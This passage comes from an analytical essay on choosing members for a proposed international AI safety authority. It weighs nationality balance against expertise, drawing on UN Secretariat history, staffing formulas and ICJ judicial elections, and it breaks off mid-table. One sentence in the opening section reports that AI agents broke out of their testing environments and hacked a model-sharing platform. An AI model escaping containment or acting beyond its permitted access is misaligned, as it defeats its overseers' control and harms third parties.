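# Appointing the members of a multinational AI safety authority: nationality balance and technical merit

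## What the authority would do and what choosing its members involves

A multinational AI safety authority is a proposed international body whose members could refuse or stop the training or deployment of an AI system on safety grounds. No such body exists as of December 2026. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for international AI bodies under seven models, one of which is a body that enforces standards or restrictions. Researchers have also written full draft treaties. The review's list of open design questions includes how centralised a new body should be and whether it should decide by consensus or simple majority, but not who should sit on it or who should pick them.

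Choosing members is hard because the authority would hold a safety veto, a binding power to block or halt work by the project it oversees. A government that has to obey this veto will want competent members, and it will probably want some of them to come from its own country. Nationality balance is a spread of members across countries or regions, whether by rule or by custom. Technical merit is proven knowledge and judgment in the field the body decides on. The two can conflict, and courts, inspectorates, central banks and scientific panels have all had to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Their rules are the nearest thing to evidence on how an AI authority might do it.

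### The decisions and the two errors

To train a large model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusts its internal parameters. The authority could decide whether a training run may start or continue, and whether the developer may deploy the finished model. Its members would have different evidence for each decision. Before a run, they would have no model to test and would have to judge from the developer's plan, the security of the site and the behaviour of earlier models. During the run, they could test intermediate versions. Before deployment, they could test the finished model, but some of the danger may come earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments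 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

The US government already exercises roughly this kind of power at the deployment stage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems (the most capable models) with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In a multinational authority, people from several countries would make decisions like these.

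Members can err by failing to stop a dangerous run or by stopping a safe one. The first error could cause irreversible harm. The second costs money, delays whatever good the model would have done, and may let a developer outside the authority's reach take the lead. If a dangerous run goes ahead, the danger may become evident, but nobody sees what a stopped run would have led to, so a correct stop and a mistaken one look much the same afterwards. This makes it difficult to judge members by their record and more important to choose them well.

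A little arithmetic shows where merit and nationality each come in. Let p be the probability that a run is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous run goes ahead, and C the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

A member who thinks the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of a needless stop should vote to stop when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.1%. For a member who puts the ratio at 100, the threshold is about 1%. If both estimate the probability at 0.5%, they will vote differently even if they agree on every technical fact. Technical merit improves the estimate of p but does much less to settle the ratio of L to C. A member's country matters to that ratio because the cost of a stop falls mostly on the state whose company is training the model, while a catastrophe might affect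 everyone.

### The call of September 2026 and the American refusal

Governments have come closest to proposing such a body in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories: leaders and ministers of 20 countries, with two from Finland, and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also lists the AI powers that had not: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Chatham House described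 the signatories as all arguably "middle powers" in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and urged states to take up the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

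Under the Call's wording, the institution would convene states once a model crosses a threshold, but it would have no safety veto, and the states would decide what to do about the model. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and fixes no thresholds. The Call also contains nothing on who would run the institution or how states would choose them.

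Donald Trump answered within a day, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any effort to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to a Xinhua report in the Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Security Council briefing that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Taken at face value, this is an objection to international control itself, and no formula for allocating seats would resolve it. Yet after a summit that month, the United States agreed with China on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents. The Indian Express opinion piece *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls this contrast paradoxical.

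Support for the Call has grown slowly since. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed it by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). That article summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who see a summit in Geneva in June 2027 as the next chance to agree on a common position. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. France published its own text on 9 November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which affirms a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe and widely available. Coverage up to late November shows no sign of formal negotiations on the institution itself.

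A vote on 25 November gives some idea of how difficult those would be. A UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union both objected. The count is a poor measure of support for an oversight body, because states vote against resolutions for many reasons and the EU objected even though the Commission president has signed the Call. Still, convening discussions is a far smaller role than holding a veto.

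Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that governments should enforce the laws they already have. By contrast, *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion piece in IPS Journal, argues that governments can create international bodies quickly, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. If states did build an AI body that quickly, they would probably take its appointment rules from an existing body, whether or not those rules were good.

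### National delegates and independent members

A national delegate is a member who votes as their government wishes, whether or not it has given formal instructions. An independent member serves in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. A member's nationality and letter of appointment do not show which of the two they are. A scientist nominated by a government may ignore its wishes for years, and a member who has sworn to be independent may follow their government's position on every vote.

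An American member who votes to let an American training run continue may be following their government's wishes or may believe that the run is safe. The difference is whether the member would have voted otherwise had the government wanted something else, and outsiders can only estimate that from many votes.

Delegates know what their governments will tolerate, and a government may be more willing to carry out a decision that its own delegate helped make. But using delegates has a serious drawback on a body with a safety veto. The governments with the most at stake in a training run are often those that hope to gain from it, so a board of delegates would reproduce the rivalry that the authority exists to restrain.

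### When balance costs merit and when it adds to it

Technical merit has at least three components, which are found in different people and different places. Knowledge of AI systems means understanding how developers train and test models and how those tests can mislead. Experience of safety engineering comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must argue in writing that a system is safe and investigate it when it fails. Judgment under uncertainty is the ability to estimate probabilities accurately from limited evidence. If a good judge assigns a 10% chance of trouble to each of many runs, about one in ten should turn out badly.

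Balance and merit conflict most sharply over knowledge of AI systems. The Indian Express piece describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no single middle power can match either of them. People who have worked on the largest training runs are therefore likely to have done so in one of these two countries, usually for a company that the authority would oversee. A Canadian or Indian researcher at a Californian laboratory could fill a seat that no American may hold, which would ease the shortage of candidates but leave the tie to the employer. Safety engineers are spread much more widely, since many countries run airlines and reactors, and there is no obvious reason for good judgment to be concentrated in two countries. A board that needs AI knowledge, safety engineering and good judgment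 can therefore achieve much of its national balance through the seats where frontier experience matters less.

Balance can also make a board more accurate. Suppose nine members decide by majority whether a run is dangerous, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if five of the nine trained in the same few laboratories and always make the same mistakes, those five decide every vote, and the board is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single member. Nine weaker members, each right 60% of the time but with independent mistakes, would reach 73%. These figures are only illustrative, and real mistakes are never fully independent, but they show that a less expert member can be worth having if that member makes different mistakes from the others. The same reasoning is an argument against appointing delegates, because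 five members who follow one government or alliance act as a single voter.

Including members from other countries could also make both American and Chinese laboratories more willing to trust the authority. A Chinese laboratory would have reason to suspect a stop order from a mostly American board, as would an American laboratory if the board were mostly Chinese. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from a funder that wants middle powers to have more influence, suggests that these countries could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who verify agreements. The need for trust supports appointing members whom both sides regard as neutral, which is a narrower aim than giving every region a seat.

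### The appointment chain

Every body that chooses members has to settle the same eight matters, even if it settles some of them by silence.

| Step | What the rule settles | How it bears on balance, merit or independence |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may stand, given qualifications, nationality and past employers | A demand for frontier laboratory experience would leave few candidates outside two countries |
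| Nomination | Who puts names forward: governments, academies or the candidates themselves | A government with the sole right to nominate can keep out any national it distrusts |
| Screening | Whether a panel of experts assesses nominees before the appointing body decides | A panel can reject weak nominees but cannot add better ones |
| Selection | Who makes the final choice, and by what vote | Regional quotas and reserved seats (places that always go to one country or region) take effect here |
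| Term | How long members serve, and whether their terms end together or at different dates | Short terms give more countries a turn; long ones give members time to learn the work |
| Renewal | Whether a member may serve again | A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it |
| Removal | Who can dismiss a member, and on what grounds | Vague grounds let governments punish an unwelcome vote |
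| Recusal | When a member must withdraw from a decision in which he or she has an interest | Withdrawal by nationality would take American members out of many of the largest cases |

What happens at one step can weaken a strict rule at another. Expert screening achieves little if each government nominates only one person and the appointing body feels bound to take someone from that country. Giving the leading AI states many seats matters less if their nationals must withdraw whenever the board considers a company from their country. The board would then lose its best-informed members in the cases where it needs them most.

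### Four ways a government can influence a member

Most independence rules forbid members to take instructions. But a government rarely needs to instruct members, because it can influence them through nomination, renewal, their next job, or access.

A government can influence the authority's decisions through its choice of nominee, before the member has cast a vote. If it wants few interruptions to its national AI programme, it can nominate a respected expert who already thinks that most runs are safe. Because that expert may be completely sincere, the influence is hard to detect and an oath cannot remove it. Competing nominees and outside screening can weaken it.

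A member who needs the home government's nomination to serve another term has to consider how each vote will look at home. A single, non-renewable term removes this pressure, but the authority then loses experienced people on a fixed date.

It also makes the next job more important, because every member not about to retire will need one. A future employer's influence is strongest under secondment, where a government lends an official and expects to get them back. AI companies can also influence members with the prospect of a job, and they can pay more. Long terms, pensions and a waiting period before certain kinds of employment all reduce this influence, but a waiting period may also put off mid-career researchers, who are likely to have the most recent knowledge.

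Access differs from the other three because a government can use it against members of any nationality. The government can deny a visa, reject a particular inspector, withhold test results, or refuse entry to a data centre. The host state, where the overseen project or the authority is located, has the most opportunity to do this. For frontier AI, that would usually be the United States or China. A member without access can still vote but has less information for estimating the danger. Appointment rules can't prevent this, so the authority would need a separate rule on access, such as one that forbids a run to start or continue while the host state keeps the members out.

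## The UN Secretariat and the Soviet proposal for three secretaries-general

The UN Secretariat is the permanent staff that carries out the member states' decisions. Its officials come from almost every country and should take orders from none of them. In 1960 its head, the secretary-general, was directing a military force in the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that no single person could use such power impartially and proposed three secretaries-general, one for each bloc of states. The Secretariat is not a board and has no safety veto, but the dispute was in effect about whether to have national delegates or independent members, and both sides gave their reasons at length.

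### From the League of Nations to the Charter

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, nearly had a staff of national delegates. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, an Oxford lecture he gave as the UN's second secretary-general, Hammarskjöld (1961) recounts that the first plan called for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, who would take turns serving the League's Council. International bureaux before the First World War had worked similarly, with officials on temporary loan from governments.

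Eric Drummond, the British official who became the League of Nations' first secretary-general, recruited an international staff. In a 1920 report to the League's Council, Arthur Balfour, its British member, said that Drummond had to find the best people available while taking care to draw them from various nations, and that once appointed they were servants of the League alone. The staff regulations later barred them from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. Drummond also kept his staff out of politics, on the model of the British civil service, and never addressed the League's Assembly.

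The UN Charter of 1945 kept most of the League of Nations' staffing principles. Under Article 100, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments must respect their independence. The drafters included the duty on governments because Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany had put pressure on their nationals in the League's service. Article 101(3) ranks merit above nationality. It makes the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in employing staff, with due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. This settles the choice between two equally good candidates from different countries, and between a strong candidate and a poor one. It helps much less when the candidate from the under-represented country is only slightly weaker, which is probably the usual case.

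Some of the proposals that states rejected in 1945 are as good evidence of their intentions as the articles are. One would have required the UN to obtain the consent of a candidate's own government before appointing him or her. Its sponsor argued that the Secretariat needed the confidence of governments, and that officials would be fully international once in post. Most states refused, because a right of consent would have let governments put pressure on the secretary-general indirectly. They also rejected a three-year term for the secretary-general, as too short for independence, and a proposal to elect deputies in the same way as the secretary-general, because the deputies would have answered to the states that elected them. They did keep a veto for the great powers over the choice of the secretary-general, because the post carried political responsibilities.

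### The Congo and the case for three executives

The Congo became independent from Belgium in June 1960. Within weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened and the province of Katanga had declared its secession. The Security Council's basic mandate, one paragraph long, authorised Hammarskjöld to give the Congolese government military assistance. According to a United Nations account, the force had 3,500 troops by 20 July. Then the government split into rival centres of authority, each of which claimed to be lawful and had supporters among the UN's members. The resolution required Hammarskjöld to consult the government but did not specify which of the rivals that meant, so almost anything his troops did would help one side.

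The Soviet Union supported the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and concluded that the UN was working against him. On 23 September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the General Assembly that Hammarskjöld formally condemned the colonialists but followed their line in practice. According to the record of the United Nations' *869th meeting* (1960), Khrushchev called for abolishing the post of secretary-general because its holder alone directed the staff and interpreted and executed the decisions of the Council and the Assembly. Three people would replace the secretary-general, representing the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist states. The proposal became known as the "troika", after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

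Khrushchev made the best version of the argument on 3 October, at the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said there had never been any saints on earth, and he did not believe that one man could weigh the interests of three groups of states with different ideas of right and wrong. He admitted that the West would have no faith in a secretary-general from a socialist country and called this understandable, but asked why the socialist countries should then believe in the impartiality of the West's candidate. By this argument, replacing Hammarskjöld with a better man would not help, because his successor would face the same impossible task.

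Khrushchev was also looking ahead to disarmament. Both sides had discussed an international armed force to keep the peace once states had given up their weapons, and he asked who would command it. He did not want the fate of millions to depend on the conscience of one official.

Khrushchev was less hostile to Hammarskjöld in private. The *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960) shows him telling the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, on 24 September that Hammarskjöld was far from the worst possible candidate. He said that each group of states would choose its own secretary, and that Moscow would not have objected if the West had nominated Hammarskjöld. Nine days later he told the Assembly that the Soviet Union could place no confidence in Hammarskjöld and called on him to resign. The private remarks fit the proposal better, because each secretary would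 have been a delegate of a group of states and would not have needed to be impartial.

Khrushchev did not set out a voting rule in his speeches of 23 September and 3 October. *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, a newspaper report from October 1961, describes the troika as a board of three men "each with a veto". Khrushchev assumed something similar when he answered critics who had warned that three executives would paralyse the organisation. He replied that the three would have to make decisions that respected the interests of every group, and that one-sided decisions were unrealistic because the West could no longer impose them by force.

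Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, one of the countries the plan was meant to benefit, spoke at the same meeting. He thought some changes to the UN's structure were desirable now that so many Asian and African states had joined. But he said an executive that was "split up and pulls in different directions" could not act adequately or fast enough, and he preferred to give it authority within the directions set by the Assembly and the Council. Hammarskjöld (1960) refused to resign, telling the Assembly that it was very easy to do so and "not so easy to stay on".

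### Hammarskjöld's reply

Hammarskjöld gave his full answer in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He began with a remark that the American columnist Walter Lippmann had attributed to Khrushchev, that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld took the remark seriously. If it was true, the experiment with an international civil service since 1919 rested on a false assumption.

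He first conceded that UN officials could no longer be neutral in the way League officials had been. Drummond's officials could stay neutral by avoiding political questions, because a higher authority decided them. But Article 98 of the Charter lets the Council and the Assembly give the secretary-general further tasks, including political ones, and Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Council on his own initiative. An official with these duties will sometimes have to take a side in a controversy.

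Hammarskjöld distinguished two meanings of neutrality. In the first, an official takes no stand on political issues, which the Charter makes impossible. In the second, an official may take a stand, but national interests, group interests and ideologies do not influence it. The Charter requires the second kind of neutrality, and an official can make a very controversial decision without violating it.

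Some critics thought Hammarskjöld should have stopped carrying out the Congo resolution once states disagreed about what it meant. He answered that states often cannot agree on specifics, and that a resolution stays in force until they withdraw it. Refusing to act would also have been a choice, and the Charter did not allow him to make it simply because acting was unpopular.

To decide such matters on an international basis, Hammarskjöld relied on the principles of the Charter, law and precedent. Where these did not settle a question, he consulted governments. He talked privately with their permanent missions in New York and set up advisory committees for the operations in Egypt and the Congo, whose members represented the governments most directly concerned and different political positions. These methods narrow an official's discretion but do not remove it, and how the official uses the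 rest is a matter of integrity. Officials may have sympathies and ideals, but they must watch themselves closely so that these do not influence their actions, as the law requires of every judge. At a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld said that there is "no neutral man", but there is "neutral action by the right kind of man".

### How well the two arguments hold up

Khrushchev was right that trust has to be mutual. An official whom half the world sees as favoring the other side will have trouble getting cooperation, however fair he is. But Khrushchev passed over the existing safeguard, which was that the Soviet Union could veto the appointment of any secretary-general, and it had accepted Hammarskjöld. The troika would have extended that veto from the appointment to every later decision.

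His reply on paralysis is the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that a decision acceptable to all three blocs exists and that the three executives will find it. In the Congo, the blocs supported rival governments, so three executives with vetoes would most likely have done nothing, which would have favoured whoever held the airfields and the radio station.

For a body with a safety veto, the effect of such a rule depends on what happens when members disagree. Suppose each of three members recognises a dangerous training run 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three must agree before the authority can stop a run, they will stop a dangerous one only about 51% of the time, and any bloc can protect its own developers. If all three must agree before a run may start, at least one will object to a dangerous run more than 99% of the time, but each bloc could also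 hold up its rivals' safe runs for reasons unrelated to safety. I doubt either rule would last long between competing AI powers.

I think Hammarskjöld's argument is better. He shows that someone with opinions can still act impartially, and his comparison with judges is fair. But he does not show how anyone else, including a government that distrusts the secretary-general, could tell whether an official is impartial. His final test is whether officials know themselves to be free of personal influences, and people are often wrong about this. He also says that when integrity brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of neutrality. That may be so, but biased officials get into conflicts too.

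Hammarskjöld's advisory committees partly fill this gap. They gave the interested governments a regular hearing but not control, and let them see how he was interpreting his mandate. In this respect he had already accepted part of what Khrushchev wanted.

### How the dispute ended

Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961 on his way to negotiate in the Congo crisis, leaving the post vacant in the middle of the dispute. NZPA-Reuter's *East-West Deadlock On U.N. Secretariat Issue*, from early October, reports that the United States and Britain thought the Assembly could appoint an interim head without the Security Council. This would have avoided a Soviet veto. The Soviet delegation insisted on a Council recommendation. But according to the report of the troika's end, it now offered to accept a single temporary head and denied wanting a veto over his work.

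On 3 November 1961, on the Security Council's recommendation, the General Assembly appointed U Thant as acting secretary-general. He was the ambassador of Burma, which belonged to neither alliance. Thant said he would choose a small number of under-secretaries as his principal advisers, including the American Ralph Bunche and the Soviet official Georgy Arkadev, and promised to consult them in a spirit of mutual understanding. This gave the Soviet Union a national among his advisers, with a right to be heard but no power to block decisions. The Secretariat kept a single head, and its staff were still barred from taking instructions from governments.

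An AI authority could copy this arrangement by giving the leading AI states advisers who see the evidence and comment before a vote. It is less clear whether those states would settle for that. In 1961 the alternative was a UN without a secretary-general, which neither side wanted, but a state that dislikes an AI authority might be content for it to have no head.

### Secondment and the Yakimetz case

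Hammarskjöld's neutral official has to be free from undue pressure, and much of that freedom depends on the terms of employment. An official on secondment has a career at home to protect. The commission that prepared the Secretariat in 1945 had already concluded that staff could not be expected to put the international interest first if they were "dependent upon" their national administrations "for their future".

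By 1961 some governments wanted seconded officials on fixed terms to be the norm. Hammarskjöld did not object to a reasonable number, particularly for short tasks that needed diplomatic or technical experience, but he thought the Secretariat's character would be in danger if short-term officials made up more than about a third of its staff. He offered no evidence for that figure, which was probably an experienced administrator's guess. Secondment has remained common in technical work, and governments lent many of the inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s.

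Secondment affected the career of Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet national working for the UN in New York on a fixed-term contract. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. His supervisor thought well of his work and wanted to keep him, but the secretary-general let the contract expire at the end of the year. Yakimetz argued that the UN had given way to his former government instead of judging him on merit, contrary to Articles 100 and 101.

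The UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard disputes between the organisation and its staff, rejected his claim in 1984. It reasoned that he had been on secondment from his government, which had to agree to any extension, so he had no right to expect renewal. The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in a 1987 advisory opinion and found, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had not erred on any question of law relating to the Charter.

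The secretary-general still had the power to offer Yakimetz a new appointment, so the outcome does not prove that the Soviet government controlled the post. But other seconded officials could see that they might well lose their UN jobs too if they broke with their governments. The lesson for an AI authority is that members who vote on whether a run goes ahead should not be on secondment, with an employer to return to at home. The authority may still need technical staff on loan, since national AI institutes and companies employ many of the people who can test a frontier model.

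### A formula for sharing out posts

Khrushchev complained in 1960 that the UN's staffing, as well as its leadership, was one-sided. Due regard to geography is too vague to guide recruitment, so the UN uses a system of "desirable ranges", which sets a target number of posts for each member state. The system covers only a defined set of professional posts in the regular budget. According to a 2018 United Nations report, the Assembly confirmed the system in December 1960, when a country's target depended only on its contribution to the budget. Two years later the Assembly added membership and population as factors, which helped poorer states, and the weights changed several times until the late 1980s.

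The WHO, the UN's health agency, adopted a formula that it describes as equivalent to the UN's own. It shares out 40% of the posts equally among the members, 55% in proportion to their budget contributions and 5% in proportion to population. If B is the total number of posts, N the number of members, c a country's share of the budget and q its share of the members' combined population, then its target is

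B × (0.40/N + 0.55c + 0.05q).

In this example, 193 members share 3,000 posts. The large contributor pays 22% of the budget and has 4% of the population, roughly the position of the United States. The small one pays 0.01% of the budget and has 0.1% of the population.

| Factor | Posts to share out | Large contributor | Small contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1,200 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Contribution | 1,650 | 363 | 0.17 |
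| Population | 150 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Target | 3,000 | about 375 | about 6.5 |

The large contributor pays 2,200 times as much as the small one and gets about 57 times as many posts. Nearly all of the small country's target comes from membership alone. The UN sets a range around each target and uses that range to guide recruitment, so no country is entitled to a particular post.

The formula works tolerably well for thousands of posts but breaks down for a small board. With nine seats, it would give the large contributor 1.1 seats and the small one about 0.02, or one seat in every 50 terms. A board of that size has to group countries or rotate seats among them. The formula also doesn't determine which posts a country gets, so a country can be within its range and have no nationals in senior posts.

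### Who gets the senior posts

Custom decides some of the most important appointments in the Secretariat. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes departments that permanent members of the Security Council have long controlled. France has traditionally supplied the head of peacekeeping, the United States the head of political affairs, Russia the head of counter-terrorism and Britain the head of humanitarian affairs. These posts are effectively reserved, although the Charter does not provide for this. A government with such a post can still put forward an excellent candidate, but the secretary-general is choosing from one country's nationals even though Article 101 requires him to look for the best.

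*Who Runs the International System?*, by the economists Novosad and Werker, tracks the nationality of the Secretariat's most senior officials over some 60 years and tests which characteristics of a country predict holding more of these posts. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted senior posts, even after an attempt to control for the competence and integrity that the Charter demands. National control of the posts changed only slowly. American influence declined, though the Secretariat remained more pro-American than the world at large.

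These correlations are between countries, so they can account for merit only roughly. Nordic countries may produce many people who are good at this kind of work. But if merit explained everything, investment in diplomacy should matter much less than it does. Lobbying by governments seems to help their nationals get posts, despite a rule that puts competence first.

More recent data partly support this. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of the staff rose significantly when one of its nationals headed the agency. But the staffs of 35 UN bodies became more representative of the world's population between 1997 and 2015. Among more than 1,600 senior UN appointments since 1950, populist governments were more likely to send under-qualified people, but only if their states were powerful. This is the most worrying result for an AI authority, because it would most need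 the cooperation of powerful states and would find their nominees the hardest to turn down.

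## Electing judges to the International Court of Justice

Other governments do sometimes reject a powerful state's nominee. In elections to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Britain lost its judge in 2017 and Russia in 2023. The ICJ is the UN's main court. It issues binding judgments in legal disputes between states and non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. Its 15 judges come from 15 countries and decide by majority vote, so it is closer in form to a safety authority than the Secretariat is. But an AI authority would have to work far faster than the ICJ does, and states can often avoid the ICJ's jurisdiction by withholding their consent.

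### Nomination and the double majority

National groups, rather than governments, nominate the candidates. These groups belong to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an older institution in The Hague that keeps a list of arbitrators. Each member state puts up to four jurists on the list, and these jurists form its national group. CNA's *Why Singapore’s historic bid for a seat on the International Court* explains that a group may nominate up to four candidates, no more than two of them its own nationals. A strong candidate can therefore collect nominations from dozens of countries. The Court's Statute, the treaty that governs it, recommends that each group first consult its country's highest court and law faculties.

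A national group of lawyers makes the nomination instead of the government, but the government picks the lawyers. In Singapore, there seems to be little separation between the two. The foreign and law ministries announced in October 2024 that the national group intended to nominate Rena Lee, the country's ambassador for international law. Her formal nomination followed in July 2026, and two ministers went to New York to support her before the vote, according to CNA's *Rena Lee, first Singaporean nominated for International Court of Justice*.

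Article 2 of the Statute calls for independent judges, elected "regardless of their nationality from among persons of high moral character", who either qualify for the highest judicial office in their own countries or are recognised experts in international law. Article 3 sets the number of judges at fifteen, "no two of whom may be nationals of the same state". Under Article 9, the bench as a whole should represent "the main forms of civilization" and the world's principal legal systems.

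The UN Charter ranks merit above geography for Secretariat staff. The Court's Statute instead requires each judge to be qualified and the bench as a whole to be balanced. Almost any serious nominee can claim to meet the qualifications in Article 2, so states are free to choose among the nominees on other grounds. No expert panel assesses the nominees before the vote, and nobody can annul an election because a winner was weak or the bench is unbalanced.

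The General Assembly and the Security Council vote at the same time, separately and by secret ballot. To win, a candidate needs an absolute majority in both, or 97 of the 193 states in the Assembly and eight of the 15 in the Council. Abstentions do not lower the threshold. The Council's permanent members have no veto, so it takes eight Council members to block a judge, whereas one permanent member can block a secretary-general. If too many candidates reach a majority, that body keeps voting until only the right number do, as UN News' *Five judges elected to United Nations’ top court* describes.

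If a seat is still vacant after three meetings, the Statute allows either organ to ask for a joint conference of six members, three from each, to agree on a name. If the conference fails, the judges already in office fill the seat from among the candidates who received votes.

Judges serve nine-year terms and may stand for re-election, but they then need the votes of governments that may have cases before the Court. Five seats come up for election every three years. A judge who replaces another mid-term serves only the rest of that term.

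### When a judge's own country is a party

ICJ judges do not have to withdraw when their own country is a party to a case. If one party has a national on the bench and the other does not, the Statute lets the other choose an extra judge, called a judge ad hoc, for that case. If neither has a national on the bench, each may choose a judge ad hoc, which can bring the number of judges to 17. Judges ad hoc vote on equal terms with the others and need not be nationals of the state that chose them. Israel first chose Aharon Barak, a former president of its supreme court, for the case that South Africa brought against it in December 2023 under the Genocide Convention.

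Recusal depends instead on what the judge has done before. Article 17 bars judges from any case they have already taken part in, for example as counsel for one of the parties. Article 24 covers other special reasons. The judge or the Court's president may raise them, and if the two disagree, the Court decides.

Losing an election matters less to a state because of the judge ad hoc. Russia has had no judge of its own since early 2024, but it can still choose one for any case to which it is a party. An AI authority could copy this by letting a state add a member whenever the board considers one of its companies. On a nine-member board, that would be one vote in ten, and the state would know that somebody it trusts had seen the evidence. But a member whom an interested government picks for a single decision is very close to a national delegate. And because so few countries train frontier models,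 an American or Chinese ad hoc member would probably sit in most of the important cases, which would make the seat permanent in practice.

### The permanent members' custom

No rule gives any country or region a seat on the Court, but by custom its regional make-up has matched the Security Council's. The Straits Times' *UN top court to hold election for 5 seats* gives the usual shares as five judges for Western Europe and Others (a UN voting group that includes Australia and Canada), three each for Africa and Asia-Pacific, and two each for Latin America and Eastern Europe. Within these shares, each of the Council's five permanent members has normally had a judge.

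China was the first exception, with no judge between 1967 and 1985. The gap is weak evidence that other states were willing to refuse a great power, because the government in Beijing took over China's UN seat only in 1971 and does not appear to have sought a place on the Court until the 1980s.

The British case is much better evidence. In 2017 the sitting British judge, Christopher Greenwood, and the sitting Indian judge, Dalveer Bhandari, competed for the last of five seats. A Lebanese candidate had already won the seat that would normally have gone to Asia. Greenwood kept a majority in the Council and Bhandari kept one in the Assembly. Voting lasted 11 rounds over 11 days, according to The Straits Times, before Britain withdrew Greenwood.

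Russia lost its seat more quickly, in November 2023, when its sitting judge, Kirill Gevorgian, stood for another term. He received five or six votes in each of five Council rounds, at least two short of a majority, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. The Assembly chose five other candidates in its first round. One was Romania's Bogdan Aurescu, so Eastern Europe still had two judges after Russia lost its seat.

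The ballot was secret and states did not have to give reasons, but the obvious explanation is Russia's invasion of Ukraine the year before. If that is right, many states held a judge answerable for his government's conduct, although Article 2 required them to disregard his nationality. This is hard to reconcile with judicial independence, because showing independence does little to help a judge win re-election if he expects to lose the seat over his government's policies regardless of his own conduct.

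### November 2025: one vote in the Council

Judge Abdulqawi Ahmed Yusuf of Somalia resigned in September 2025 with about 16 months of his term left. All four candidates to replace him were African, although no rule required it. The national groups were less disciplined than the regions. South Africa's group nominated two rival candidates, Phoebe Okowa of Kenya and Charles Jalloh of Sierra Leone.

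On 12 November, the General Assembly and the Security Council at first chose different candidates. The figures come from two United Nations releases, *Security Council Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice* and *General Assembly Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice*.

| Candidate | Council, rounds 1 to 3 | Assembly, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoebe Okowa (Kenya) | 6, 6, 8 | 78, 91, 104, 106 |
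| Charles Jalloh (Sierra Leone) | 5, 8, 7 | 58, 66, 61, 79 |
| Taoheed Elias (Nigeria) | 3, 1, withdrew | 40, 31, 23, withdrew |
| Paul Kuruk (Ghana) | 1, withdrew | 9, withdrew |

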